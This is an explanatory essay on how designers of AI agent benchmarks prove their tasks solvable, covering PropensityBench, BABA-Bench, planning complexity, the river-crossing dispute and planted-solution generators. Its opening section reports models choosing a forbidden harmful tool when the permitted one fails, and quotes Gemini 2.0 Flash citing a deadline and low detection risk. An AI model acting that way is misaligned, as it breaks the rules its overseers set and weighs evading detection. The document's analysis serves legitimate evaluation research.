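The validation tests listed in the paper's appendices check that the agent can obtain all the inputs to the harmless tool, but not that the tool completes the task. The graph stops one step before that tool, so it doesn't cover what happens when the agent calls it. The appendices' description of the scenario format calls the harmless tool "guaranteed to be callable" but also lists the errors that it "always returns". The agent can therefore always make a correct call to the harmless tool, but it can complete the task only with the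 harmful one.

The check still rules out the possibility that an agent chose the harmful tool because the getters could not supply an input for the harmless one. But it does not support the paper's stronger argument that both routes are equally effective, so an agent's choice reflects only its inclination. The routes are equally effective in the scenario that the agent's instructions describe, but not in the simulation itself.

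PropensityBench measures whether an agent will break a rule when the permitted method keeps failing. This is useful because real services do fail, but it is different from measuring whether an agent prefers harm when both methods work. In runs that ended with the harmful tool, the 12 models had first called the harmless tool 2.9 times on average. In a published sample run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "The safe path is blocked" just before it switched to the harmful tool, along with remarks about the deadline and the low risk of detection.

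On average, the models used the harmful tool in 46.9% of tasks with pressure messages and in 18.6% without them. The harmless tool failed in both conditions, so neither figure shows how often the models would use the harmful tool if the harmless one worked. A third condition with a working harmless tool would have measured this directly.

A model can still pass the test, even though it can never complete its assignment acceptably. A run counts against the model only if the model calls the harmful tool, so it can do well by retrying the harmless tool or giving up.

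### How BABA-Bench certifies its tasks

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) extends the search to cover the whole task. Its 47 simulated cases, called worlds, are based on real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care. The agent begins with a short brief and very few contacts. It has to find the right insurers, clinics and suppliers, get information from them and arrange what the patient needs. To pass, it must achieve every required outcome, have permission and evidence for what it does, and avoid all prohibited actions. The two best of 14 models passed 52.5% of their runs.

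Human advocates review the notes on each case, and a language model called the compiler turns the notes into a graph. The graph records who knows each fact and what the agent needs before it can obtain a document or carry out an action. A language model can easily create a circular dependency like the one in the inhaler example, so each world has to pass two tests.

The first test is a search program called the graph oracle. It works backwards from the required outcomes to set aside optional tasks and irrelevant parties. It then runs forward chaining in seven steps:

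1. Start with the facts, documents, contacts and permissions available on the first day.
2. Read every document that is available.
3. Ask for every fact whose source is reachable and whose conditions, including any conditions on time, hold.
4. Carry out every action and submit every form that the rules allow and whose prerequisites are in place.
5. Check any required status that has become available, such as whether a delivery has arrived.
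6. If nothing more can make progress at the current time, move the simulated clock to the next relevant event.
7. Stop when all the required outcomes are in place or when nothing new appears.

One world concerns a woman whose walker has broken beyond repair. The oracle found a route of 27 operations over five simulated days. The patient says what kind of walker she needs and gives a clue about who prescribes her equipment. That clue and a public directory lead to a hospital operator, who provides the clinic's direct number. The patient then consents separately to contact with the clinic, her insurer, the repair company and a charity that delivers equipment. The next steps are to request a new prescription, wait two days, arrange the delivery, wait two more days, confirm that the walker has arrived, and wait one more day for a letter from the repair company. Across all 47 worlds, the routes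 range from 2 to 45 operations, with a median of 16.

The oracle can read the hidden graph, so its route might depend on something an agent cannot see or do. To rule this out, the second test uses a program that restarts the world and follows the route with only the agent's tools and the information they reveal. The program must reproduce each result, achieve every required outcome within the agent's limit of 150 actions, and avoid all prohibited actions. It also checks that the environment refuses access to a document the agent does not yet hold, so the route must include asking its owner for it.

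If a world fails either test, the compiler gets up to three attempts to repair it. A repair could make a world solvable by making it trivial, and the compiler often produced worlds in which the agent only had to ask questions. Vasudevan and colleagues therefore also require every world to include actions that change something.

Once a world has passed, the researchers add what they call friction. For example, a surgeon's office may answer only the third call, or an unrelated hospital may appear among the contacts. Such a change can make the world unsolvable, for example if a new delay lasts beyond a deadline. The researchers therefore rerun both tests after each change and keep the change only if the world still passes.

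The two tests show that the goal is reachable, that the grader accepts the result and that the known route fits the budget. They also provide stronger evidence than an ordinary replay that an agent could succeed using only what it can learn, because the grader requires support for every fact the agent uses. The route therefore cannot rely on an answer that only the task's author knows. But Vasudevan and colleagues note that the tests do not prove that a model will discover the route, and two models passed far more often when the researchers gave them the route. Although the walker case had passed both tests, none of the 42 runs in the main evaluation achieved all its required outcomes.

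The proof does not cover the language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, that translates agents' ordinary-language requests into operations the simulation understands. The researchers tested this translator on requests from the verified routes but did not measure its accuracy on the evaluated runs. They repeat a run if the translator cannot interpret a request or resolve conflicting readings of it, but a sound request may still fail if the translator confidently chooses the wrong operation.

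### Why the search is cheap

Vasudevan and colleagues describe their worlds as monotone, meaning that the agent never loses a fact it has learned and no permitted action closes off another permitted route. The search can therefore take each step as soon as it becomes available, and it never has to go back and try a different order.

A typical BABA-Bench world has 31 facts. If the agent can only gain facts, the search adds at most 31 before it stops. If the agent could also lose facts, the search might have to examine every combination of them, and there are more than two billion.

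Monotonicity also helps the agent, because in a monotone world it cannot get trapped and could in principle keep trying every permitted action until it reached the goal. This is why the two-door task becomes solvable when a wrong door merely closes again. The strategy works in every world that fits the instruction, as long as the agent can tell which actions the rules permit and has a large enough budget. BABA-Bench limits the agent to 150 actions to prevent brute force, and an agent that tried everything would soon do something prohibited.

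Without monotonicity, the general problem is much harder. Planning researchers often describe tasks in a notation called STRIPS, in which a state is a set of facts, and each action has preconditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether such a task has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in that class, because every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently (*Introduction to AI Planning*, 2024).

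Computer scientists expect that no method can solve all such problems in polynomial time. This concerns the worst case, and many individual planning tasks are easy. If the number of possible states is small, a task generator can search them all.

The problem remains PSPACE-complete even when each action changes only one fact and has at most two preconditions. Bylander had conjectured that limits like these would make it easier, but later work disproved this, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026).

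*Introduction to AI Planning* notes that a program can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists if actions never delete facts and never require a fact to be absent. Without the second restriction, gaining a fact could prevent a later action. For example, if a charity lends walkers only to patients who have no order pending, placing an order would rule out the loan.

Finding the shortest plan is still hard under these restrictions, which matters when a task has a budget. Forward chaining finds a route but not necessarily the shortest one, and Vasudevan and colleagues do not claim that their routes are the shortest. A route that fits the budget shows that the budget is large enough, but when a route exceeds it, a shorter one may still exist.

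### One-time appeals and deadlines

This example shows what goes wrong when a task is not monotone. Suppose an insurer has refused to pay for a patient's wheelchair and home nurse. The insurer will accept only one appeal, and any appeal that includes a doctor's letter succeeds. The agent already has the letter, and its goal is to get both refusals overturned.

Simple forward chaining never removes anything from its list, so the right to appeal stays there after the agent has used it. The search then finds a plan in which the agent appeals twice, first for the wheelchair and then for the nurse, and certifies an impossible task as solvable.

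A search that keeps track of the used appeal can still be wrong. Suppose the agent needs only the wheelchair, but the doctor's letter will take three days to arrive. If the search takes every available step immediately, it will appeal without the letter, lose, and report that the task has no solution, even though waiting would have worked. To get both cases right, the program has to compare different orders of actions, which is why general planning takes so much computation.

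The same problem arises with software tools. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) gives the example of a call that switches off a setting a later call needs.

Forward chaining can still show that such a task has no solution, but it can't show that the task has one. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) describes a planner that simplifies a task by ignoring everything its actions delete. Any plan that solves the real task also solves the simplified one, so if the simplified task has no solution, the real task has none either. If the simplified task does have a solution, the designer still needs a fuller search or a successful run in the real environment to find out whether the real task has one.

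An irreversible action breaks monotonicity only if it prevents something else the agent needs to do. In BABA-Bench, an agent cannot take back an appeal it has submitted or records it has sent to the wrong party. The submitted appeal causes no difficulty for the search if it only adds to what the agent has done. Vasudevan and colleagues claim only that safe actions do not block other safe routes, so a prohibited action may still do permanent damage.

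Deadlines break monotonicity even if the agent does nothing, because an option can disappear as time passes. In one BABA-Bench case, a man needs an assessment for an electric scooter, and the supplier's local branch stops taking bookings at 10 a.m. on a Saturday. An agent that could make the booking on Friday can no longer make it on Sunday, whatever it has learned in between.

The oracle handles this by including time among the conditions it checks and advancing the clock only when it can make no more progress at the current time, so it does everything as early as possible. If actions take no simulated time and acting early never causes harm, no other order of actions could reach the booking sooner, so any deadline the oracle misses is impossible to meet.

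Acting early could be a mistake in some worlds. For example, if an approval expired after two days, it might be better to request it later. The oracle could then miss a solution and reject a sound world. It is much less likely to certify a broken one, because the replay has to meet the same deadlines in the running environment. Rejecting a sound world is the less serious error for a benchmark designer, since it leads only to some extra repairs or a discarded task.

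The certificate shows that a route exists at the start of the run, but because of deadlines, one may not remain after a mistake. If an agent spends several simulated days waiting for an irrelevant office to call back, bookings may close, leaving it no way to succeed.

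## How can tasks be generated so that a solution exists?

Many designers create benchmark tasks with a generator, a program that turns random numbers into new task instances, instead of writing them one at a time. A generator supplies as many tasks as they want, and a model is unlikely to have seen any of them in training. But a random combination of starting state, rules and goal often has no solution.

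### Why random generation fails

The 15-puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order and the gap is in the bottom right corner. If someone takes out the tiles and puts them back at random, the puzzle can't be solved half of the time.

If we treat the gap as a sixteenth tile, each move swaps two tiles. If we also colour the squares like a chessboard, each move takes the gap to a square of the other colour, so a gap that starts and ends in the same corner has made an even number of moves, and therefore of swaps. Exchanging only tiles 14 and 15 takes one swap. No arrangement can result from both an odd and an even number of swaps, so sliding can never exchange only those two tiles. The same argument works wherever the gap starts. It rules out exactly half of all arrangements, and the other half can all be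 solved.

In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) trained agents in small grid worlds with rooms, doors, keys and balls. The tasks had one to five steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. When the researchers sampled tasks and worlds separately, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. A task might, for example, ask the agent to open a red door in a world with no doors. Each extra step adds another chance that the task is impossible. If each step had an independent 50% chance of being possible, a five-step task would be possible about 3% of the time.

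The researchers then restricted each task to objects that its world contained, which raised the share of solvable tasks to 83.4%. This rule still doesn't guarantee a solution, because a world may contain the right key in a place the agent cannot reach. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that a guarantee may require solving the problem during generation.

### The river-crossing dispute

A designer can also make a solvable puzzle impossible by enlarging it. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They gave these models four puzzles and increased the size of each. Accuracy fell to zero above a certain size, and the researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

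In one of the puzzles, actors and their theatrical agents, one per actor, must cross a river by boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present, and the boat cannot cross empty. The boat held two people in puzzles with two or three pairs and three people in larger ones. The original experiments included puzzles with six or more pairs, which cannot be solved with a three-person boat.

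If any agent is on a bank, every actor there needs their own agent there too, so the bank cannot hold more actors than agents. If both banks have agents, each must therefore hold only complete pairs, because there are equally many actors and agents in total.

With six pairs, all six agents start on the near bank. The boat can take at most three of them across, which leaves at least three complete pairs behind. Somebody must then row back. One person alone would break up a pair, so the boat returns with either all the agents who had crossed, which undoes their progress, or one complete pair. If a pair returns, the near bank has at least four pairs. The next crossing can take one pair, which only reverses the last move, or all the agents on the near bank, which is impossible because there are at least four of them and the boat holds three.

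With five pairs, the same plan only just works. Three agents cross to join their actors, leaving two pairs on the near bank. One pair returns, and the three agents now on the near bank cross together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that a boat for *k* people can carry at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across if *k* is two or three, and any number of pairs if *k* is four or more.

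A program could have found the problem before the experiment. Each person and the boat can be on either of two banks, so *n* pairs have 2^(2*n* + 1) arrangements, as *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates. For six pairs that is 8,192, few enough for an ordinary computer to check almost instantly.

The best-known criticism, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. It pointed out that the experiment had counted models as failing when they did not solve impossible puzzles, and urged researchers to verify that puzzles are solvable before testing models on them. Lawsen wrote the comment with the AI model Claude Opus and, according to The Decoder, later called it a joke filled with errors. The proof above supports the objection about the river crossing, which does not depend on the comment's other arguments.

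Lawsen overstated one point, writing that models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but the comment gives no example of a model doing so. A model that correctly replied that no solution existed would certainly have failed, since the instructions asked for a complete list of moves. However, a zero could equally have come from a model that listed illegal moves without noticing that the problem was unsolvable.

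Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper and restricted the river-crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs. They wrote that at six pairs the best boat size becomes four, which changes the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning, but they did not describe the larger puzzles as impossible. A boat for four does make the puzzle much easier, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and these two moves can repeat until everyone is across.

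They also argued that their main findings stood, because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings. This is a good reply, because the puzzle has a solution under the general rule when there are three pairs and a boat for two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, made valid moves only up to the fourth in this puzzle, but it almost always solved a 31-move version of the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs.

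The puzzles with six or more pairs are impossible, so neither the models' scores nor the length of their reasoning on them is evidence about the models. The researchers had found that models wrote less as puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, and they saw this as a further limitation, but giving up early on an impossible puzzle may be sensible. Without those puzzles, the river crossing also provides little evidence of how accuracy changes with size, because only a few sizes remain and the boat's capacity increases between three and four pairs.

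This objection doesn't affect the other three puzzles, which always have solutions. Lawsen objected to the Tower of Hanoi for a different reason. It needs 2^*n* − 1 moves for *n* disks, so at about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens. The models could write at most 64,000, so they couldn't write out the full list of moves even though the puzzle was solvable in principle. Shojaee and colleagues responded by removing puzzles with more than 12 disks. The models had already begun to fail at seven or eight disks, and on the eight-disk puzzle they typically made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves. The token limit therefore doesn't explain the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues reported for the models of early 2025.

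### Planting a solution

A generator can avoid impossible tasks by choosing the solution first. For the 15-puzzle, it can start with the finished arrangement and make random legal moves. Playing those moves backwards solves the puzzle.

Logic formulas show the method most clearly. Suppose the task is to set a number of variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause joins three variables with "or", and any of them may carry a "not". One clause might read "A or B or not C". The generator works in four steps:

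1. Choose a hidden assignment at random, for example A true, B false and C true.
2. Draw a random clause by picking three variables and deciding by coin toss which of them to negate.
3. Keep the clause if the hidden assignment satisfies it. "A or B or not C" stays because A is true. "Not A or B or not C" goes, because all three of its parts are false.
4. Repeat until there are enough clauses, then give the agent the list without the assignment.

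The hidden assignment satisfies every clause the generator kept, so the formula must have a solution. The assignment also serves as a certificate of solvability. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes how to check the formula clause by clause without having to trust the program that found the assignment.

Without step 3, long formulas would almost never have a solution. A random clause rules out one in eight assignments. With 20 variables there are about a million assignments, and the average number that satisfy all 200 random clauses is 2^20 × (7/8)^200, or about 0.0000026. Fewer than three in a million such formulas therefore have a solution.

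However, planting solutions overrepresents loosely constrained tasks. A formula with 100 satisfying assignments could have been generated from any of them, so it is 100 times as likely to be produced as a formula with only one.

The formula can also contain clues to the hidden assignment. Of the eight ways to place the negations in a clause, the generator rejects the one that makes all three parts false. In the remaining seven, 12 of the 21 parts are true. A variable that is true in the hidden assignment therefore tends to appear without a "not", and in a long formula an agent could guess many of the values by counting how often each variable appears with and without one. A designer can remove this shortcut by choosing clauses with only one true part more often, until true and false parts are equally common.

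Generating a task from a chosen end state gives a weaker guarantee that it can be solved than generating it from a route to that state. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents have to discover how an environment works by acting in it. In Repo System, one of its four environments, the agent has to install compatible versions of a set of software packages. The generator first picks a version of each package and then creates compatibility rules that this combination satisfies.

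This proves that a working combination exists, but not that the agent can reach it. Installing one package may automatically upgrade, downgrade or remove others, so a combination could satisfy every rule even if no sequence of commands produces it. Human testers solved every Repo System task at least once in four attempts, which is better evidence that solutions can be reached than the generation method is.

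### Ordering the dependencies

Another approach is to order a task's parts and let each part depend only on earlier ones. This rules out circular dependencies, such as the one in the inhaler example, where two tools each needed the other's output.

OdysseyArena generates solvable tasks in an environment called Turn On Lights. The agent sees a row of lights, all off, and has to turn them all on within 200 steps. The generator puts the lights in an order and gives each one after the first a hidden condition that refers only to earlier lights. If the agent tries to switch a light whose condition does not hold, the light stays as it is and the agent gets only a general failure message. The generator also shuffles the labels so that the agent cannot read the order from them.

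A condition may require an earlier light to be off, so turning on the lights in order can fail. Suppose the second light works only while the first is off, and the third works only while the first is on and the second is off. This sequence solves it:

1. Turn on the first light.
2. Turn on the third.
3. Turn off the first.
4. Turn on the second.
5. Turn the first back on.

Xu and colleagues write that the ordering ensures that a solution always exists. This is correct as long as some setting of the earlier lights satisfies each condition, which rules out contradictory conditions such as one requiring the first light to be both on and off. The agent can always switch the first light. If it can put the first few lights into any pattern, it can choose one that satisfies the next light's condition, switch that light, and then rearrange the earlier ones, because their conditions do not refer to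 it. Repeating this argument for each light shows that the agent can reach every pattern, including the one with all the lights on.

The ordering guarantees a solution but not a short one. Suppose each light can be switched only when the light just before it is on and all earlier lights are off, as in an old puzzle called the Chinese rings. The puzzle takes five steps with three lights but 341 with nine, which is over the limit of 200.

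### Generating freely and filtering

A generator can also produce tasks without such structure, search each one for a solution, and discard those that have none. Xu and colleagues do this for Turn On Lights in addition to ordering the conditions. The search can begin with all the lights off, list every pattern the agent could reach in one step, then every new pattern it could reach in two, and so on. If it runs out of new patterns before all the lights are on, the task has no solution. The search would therefore detect a contradictory condition that the ordering had not prevented.

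The researchers also discard any task whose shortest solution takes no more than a set number of steps, because an agent might solve it with a few lucky guesses.

Neither of the two conditions for keeping a task requires the shortest solution to fit within the 200-step limit, although the search already finds its length. The results suggest that the limit is long enough. Human testers solved all 30 tasks in the standard set at least once, and several models, including GPT-5, solved all of them when given the rules. Without the rules, GPT-5 passed 28% of its attempts. The search therefore shows that a solution exists for someone who knows the rules, but it doesn't measure how hard the rules are to discover.

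OdysseyArena's other two environments have weaker guarantees. AI Trading has no pass mark, so an agent can make more or less profit but cannot fail. In Energy Dispatch, the agent runs a power grid for 120 days and must meet demand within a budget, keep the grid stable and limit its use of thermal power. Xu and colleagues set the total capacity above peak demand and the budget at 4.2 times demand, and tuned the remaining values so that a policy that plans ahead should succeed. They report no search or reference solution for these tasks, so the requirements may be achievable separately but not all together.

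Human testers solved 60% of the Energy Dispatch tasks at least once in four attempts, and no model solved more than 40%. Up to 40% of the tasks may therefore have neither a proof that they can be solved nor a recorded success. Most models scored zero in this environment, and those zeros are harder to interpret than zeros in Turn On Lights.

### VeriWorld's certificates

Designers can combine these methods and choose a different guarantee for each kind of task. *VERIWORLD* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of 11 tasks that test models' spatial reasoning in simulated 3D scenes.

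| Task | What the agent does | Evidence that a solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| MazeNavFPS | Walks through a maze | Lean theorems for some mazes, construction for the rest |
| DropToTarget | Designs a surface that guides a falling ball to a target | Deterministic physics simulation |
| CurvyBilliards | Rolls a ball over a curved surface to a target | Deterministic physics simulation |
| BoxFold | Folds a flat layout into a cube | Construction: the layout is an unfolded cube |
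| LightWar | Fires a projectile at a distant beacon | Construction: some arc reaches any visible target |
| Billiards | Pockets balls on a pool table | Construction |
| SceneGrounding, ObjectGrounding | Recovers a camera position or locates an object | Construction: the position is itself the answer |
| MovingShooter | Hits a target that moves in a circle | None |

The list does not classify two other tasks, which involve flying through a tunnel and placing an object on a platform, but models have solved both many times.

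A deterministic physics simulation can certify that a task is solvable, because a launch that works once will always work. This matters most in CurvyBilliards, where the best score in the main results was 28% and a reader might otherwise suspect that many targets were impossible to hit.

How a task is built can show that it has a solution, but some of these arguments are stronger than others. The argument for BoxFold is close to a proof, since reversing the unfolding produces the cube. The claim about arcs in LightWar doesn't account for obstacles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the beacon in all 30 scenes when given the coordinates. For Billiards, Zheng and colleagues give no separate reason why an agent should be able to pocket five balls in five shots, so a score below 100% may partly reflect the layout of the table.

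No certificate shows that MovingShooter's tasks can be solved, and no model hit the target using only images. When GPT-5.2 received equations of motion instead, it succeeded in 45% of 20 scenes, so at least the scenes it solved have solutions. The equations use a rotated coordinate system, but the instructions do not state the angle, so a model could calculate correctly and still aim in the wrong direction.

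The maze certificates are the most formal. They are theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. Each theorem states that a path connects the start to the goal in the maze generated from a given seed, the number that fixes the generator's random choices. The published theorems cover nine seeds each for three-by-three and four-by-four mazes, but only three for five-by-five mazes. One experiment used nine five-by-five mazes, six of which had no theorem.

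In the mazes without theorems, every cell should still be reachable from every other, because the generator starts with every cell walled off and moves from cell to cell, removing walls and backing out of dead ends, until it has visited them all. The theorems mainly guard against programming mistakes. A separate script checks that the benchmark's generator produces the same grids as the Lean version for selected seeds.

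A Lean proof concerns a grid of cells, while the agent walks through a rendered 3D world. The proof leaves several things open:

- The 3D scene may not match the grid. A misplaced wall could block an opening, or an opening could be too narrow for the agent's simulated body.
- The movement commands may not do what the grid model assumes. The agent moves by distances and angles, not from cell to cell, and could get stuck on a corner.
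- The grader may fail to register that the agent has reached the goal.
- The images may not give the agent enough information to find its way.
- The route may take more moves than the budget allows. Zheng and colleagues state that none of their checks covers this.

A successful run in the rendered world tests all of these at once. In the most favourable set-up, with distance readings and several moves per turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 29 of 30 mazes within budgets of 125 to 210 moves. For those 29 mazes, the successful run is stronger evidence that the task works as a whole than the theorem is. The theorem is more useful for the maze the model failed, because it rules out one explanation for the failure.

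### What a filter leaves out

When a generator keeps only the tasks that a solver has solved, the benchmark leaves out any solvable tasks that the solver couldn't solve. A task may still have a solution even if the solver runs out of time. Showing that it has none takes a proof, such as the proof that the river-crossing puzzle can't be solved with six pairs and a boat that holds three.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 tasks, of which 600 have solutions. The solver finds 500 of these within its time limit, and the designer discards everything else, including the 100 hardest solvable tasks. An agent that solves 90% of the 500 easier tasks and 20% of the 100 hardest would score 78% on all 600 solvable tasks, but 90% on the benchmark. The difference could be larger if the agent and the solver work in similar ways, because they are then likely to fail on the same tasks.

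Huang and Deng test how faithfully language models report a solver's results. They use only formulas that the solver decided without a timeout, which is reasonable because they need to know the right answer. But in a benchmark of logical reasoning, the same rule would remove the formulas most likely to separate strong agents from weak ones.

A filter based on an agent's own successes can have the same effect. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues wanted their agents to practise on problems with the largest gap between the best possible result and the agent's current one. They could not calculate the best possible result, so they used the agent's best result so far. With this filter, the solvable share of the stored problems eventually approached 100%. But if an agent has never solved a problem, its best result so far is zero, whether the problem is impossible or just too hard, so the method tends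 to skip both kinds.

An exhaustive search avoids this bias if it finishes, because it finds every solution, including those that are hard to find. But each extra light in Turn On Lights doubles the number of patterns to check. Ten lights have 1,024 patterns, and 40 have about a trillion. Designers who insist on a complete search are therefore limited to fairly small tasks.

Planting works at any size, so designers can use it to measure how often a filter discards solvable tasks. They can plant solutions in a batch of large tasks, run the solver on them, and count the timeouts, each of which is a solvable task the filter would have discarded. The count is only a rough guide to ordinary random tasks, since planted ones tend to have more solutions and may be easier to solve.

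## When can an agent work out rules it has not been told?

Some benchmarks hide how the environment works and test whether an agent can discover it. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 such text games. The player sees a short string of characters and a few possible actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 69 of the 70 games when the researchers gave it the rules, but only 18 without them.

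Such a task is therefore solvable only if there is a path to the goal and the agent can find out which of the possible rules applies. In the notation used earlier, *W* contains one world for each rule in the candidate family, and a single policy has to succeed in all of them.

### A hidden threshold

Suppose the environment has a hidden threshold, a whole number from 1 to 8, and the agent has one chance to name it. Before answering, the agent may submit numbers from 1 to 8 and learn whether each one reaches the threshold, meaning that it is at least as large. Three queries are enough if each one halves the remaining possibilities. With a threshold of 6, the agent could proceed like this:

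1. It submits 4 and the answer is no, which leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8.
2. It submits 6 and the answer is yes, which leaves 5 and 6.
3. It submits 5 and the answer is no, which leaves only 6.

If the query tool instead always submits 8, the reply is yes whatever the threshold is, so the agent learns nothing about the threshold however many queries it makes. The task author's reference solution, "answer 6", passes in both versions.

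A hidden rule is identifiable if an agent can use the permitted queries to narrow the candidates down to one. An agent can sometimes pass without identifying the rule, because it only needs to know enough to choose the right action.

### Five conditions

If five conditions all hold, an agent that knows the candidate family and has enough queries can always work out what to do. Changing the threshold task shows what each condition contributes.

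The answers must be repeatable. If the environment drew a new threshold after every query, the agent could not combine the answers, because each would be about a different threshold. Answers that are only sometimes wrong can still help, as in the tiger problem.

The agent must also be able to choose its inputs. If the environment picked numbers at random, an agent facing a threshold of 5 would have to wait until both 4 and 5 had come up. That would take 12 draws on average, with no upper limit. A designer who supplies the evidence instead has to check that there is enough of it. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) calculates the minimum evidence needed to recover each hidden rule in its text games. On most tasks, two language models did better as the evidence increased to that minimum, but doubling it brought no further gain.

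The family of candidate rules must be restricted. If the threshold could be any whole number, the agent could submit 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it got a yes, then repeatedly halve the remaining range. It would always find the threshold eventually, but no query limit set in advance would be enough for every threshold. If the hidden rule could be any pattern of yes and no answers over all whole numbers, no finite number of queries would identify it. A family can still be infinite if its form is simple enough. For example, there are infinitely many straight lines, but two points are enough to identify one.

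If two candidate rules require different actions, the agent must have a permitted query that tells them apart. An agent that could submit only even numbers could not distinguish a threshold of 3 from a threshold of 4, because 2 is below both and 4, 6 and 8 reach both. This would not matter if the agent only had to say whether the threshold was above 4. Checking pairs of rules is enough when each rule has exactly one right action. When a rule allows several actions, the designer has to check that at least one action is acceptable under all the rules the agent cannot tell apart. For example, if one rule allows A or B, another B or C, and a third A or C, every pair shares an action but no action is acceptable under all three.

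The choice of query matters even when the set of possible rules is small. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) draws its hidden rules from four families. In one, the output is the smallest amount by which any input exceeds its own threshold, and in another it is the largest. If there are two inputs and each exceeds its threshold by 2, both rules output 2. To tell the rules apart, an agent needs a query where the amounts differ, such as 1 and 4.

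A program cannot compare every pair in an infinite family. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) instead calculates how a model's predictions respond to small changes in its unknown constants. If some combination of changes leaves every prediction the same, no experiment of that kind can determine the constants separately. In one equation for an electrical circuit, for example, doubling two constants and halving the third changes nothing that the agent can measure. Of 62 systems of equations from a published benchmark, 60 passed the test on data from a single run. The test covers only nearby values, so it can miss a very different set of constants that fits equally well.

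Finally, the queries must not do irreversible damage. Suppose the threshold is the load at which a shelf breaks. If the first break ends the task, the agent cannot safely try even a load of 1, so it is no better off than at the two doors. If it is allowed to break one shelf, it has to start at 1 and go up one step at a time, which takes up to seven queries. If it is allowed to break two, four queries are enough. Many of the games that Battleday and colleagues built include a "creative mode", where the player can experiment without using up the level's limited steps. Its rules are sometimes similar but not identical to those of the main game, so some of what the player learns there may not apply.

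### How many queries are needed?

Let *H* be the candidate family and *Y* the set of possible answers to a query. After *q* queries, there are at most |*Y*|^*q* different sequences of answers. If two candidates always produce the same sequence, the agent cannot distinguish them, so identifying every candidate requires |*Y*|^*q* ≥ |*H*|. In the worst case, the agent therefore needs at least

*q* ≥ log|*H*| / log|*Y*|

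queries, rounded up. For the threshold, this is log 8 / log 2 = 3, which halving achieves.

An agent can need many more attempts than the lower bound. A lock with 10,000 possible codes, which either opens or stays shut, has a lower bound of 14 attempts. But each failed attempt rules out only one code, so identifying the right one can take 9,999 attempts.

An elimination procedure gives an upper bound:

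1. List all the candidates.
2. Find a permitted query for which the remaining candidates predict different answers.
3. Make the query and cross out every candidate that predicted a different answer from the one received.
4. Repeat until all the remaining candidates call for the same action.

Each query rules out at least one candidate, so the agent needs at most |*H*| − 1 queries. A designer who can list the family can run the procedure once for each candidate and record the largest number of queries it takes. A budget that covers that many queries plus the steps of the solution is enough for any agent that knows the family and follows the procedure.

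In practice, agents rarely start with a list of candidate rules. *Schema* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-6 Astra had to discover which strings of the letters a, b, c and d satisfied a hidden rule. An early guess was that valid strings had to start and end with "a", but the game then accepted "ac". The agent switched to the rule that a string must contain more a's than b's, which correctly predicted the answers for "baa", "abba" and "cad". An agent that generates candidates as it goes may never generate the right rule, so it is not guaranteed to finish within |*H*| − 1 queries.

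### ORACLE's estimates

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to the ORACLE benchmark, which has 96 environments of six kinds, including circuits, ciphers, physical systems and puzzles. In most of them, a model makes a fixed number of queries to a hidden function and then has to predict its output for new inputs. The researchers tested 19 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, and compared the estimated minimum number of queries with the number that people used and the number that models could make.

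| Example | Estimated minimum | People used | Models' limit | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher | 1 | 1 | 10 | 64% |
| Vigenère cipher | 2–3 | about 3 | 10 | 15% |
| Sequence of XOR circuits, 8 inputs | 6–9 | about 7 | 10 | 64% |
| Adding circuit, 10 inputs | 11–14 | about 12 | 10 | 24% |
| Uniform motion in a line | 2 | 2 | 10 | 100% |
| Double pendulum | 6–8 | about 8 | 10 | 21% |
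| Wordle with 8 letters | 2–3 | about 4 | 10 | 100% |
| Four such Wordles at once | 8–12 | about 15 | 10 | 0% |

The accuracies for ciphers and circuits match averages that Yin and colleagues report elsewhere for groups of easy or hard environments, so they probably do not describe the single example in each row.

A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same amount, so one query containing the whole alphabet reveals it. A Vigenère cipher shifts letters by amounts set by a repeating keyword, so a query that repeats one letter many times reveals the keyword. The models had several times as many queries as they needed, but they often queried only single letters or short words.

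The adding circuit has a limit of 10 queries and an estimated need of 11 to 14, but the estimate does not prove that 10 are too few. It counts the queries used by one strategy, which is to switch all the inputs off, switch on one at a time, and then make a few more queries for circuits with several layers. Human testers scored 67% on three hard circuits with only 10 queries, so the limit does not make all of them unsolvable.

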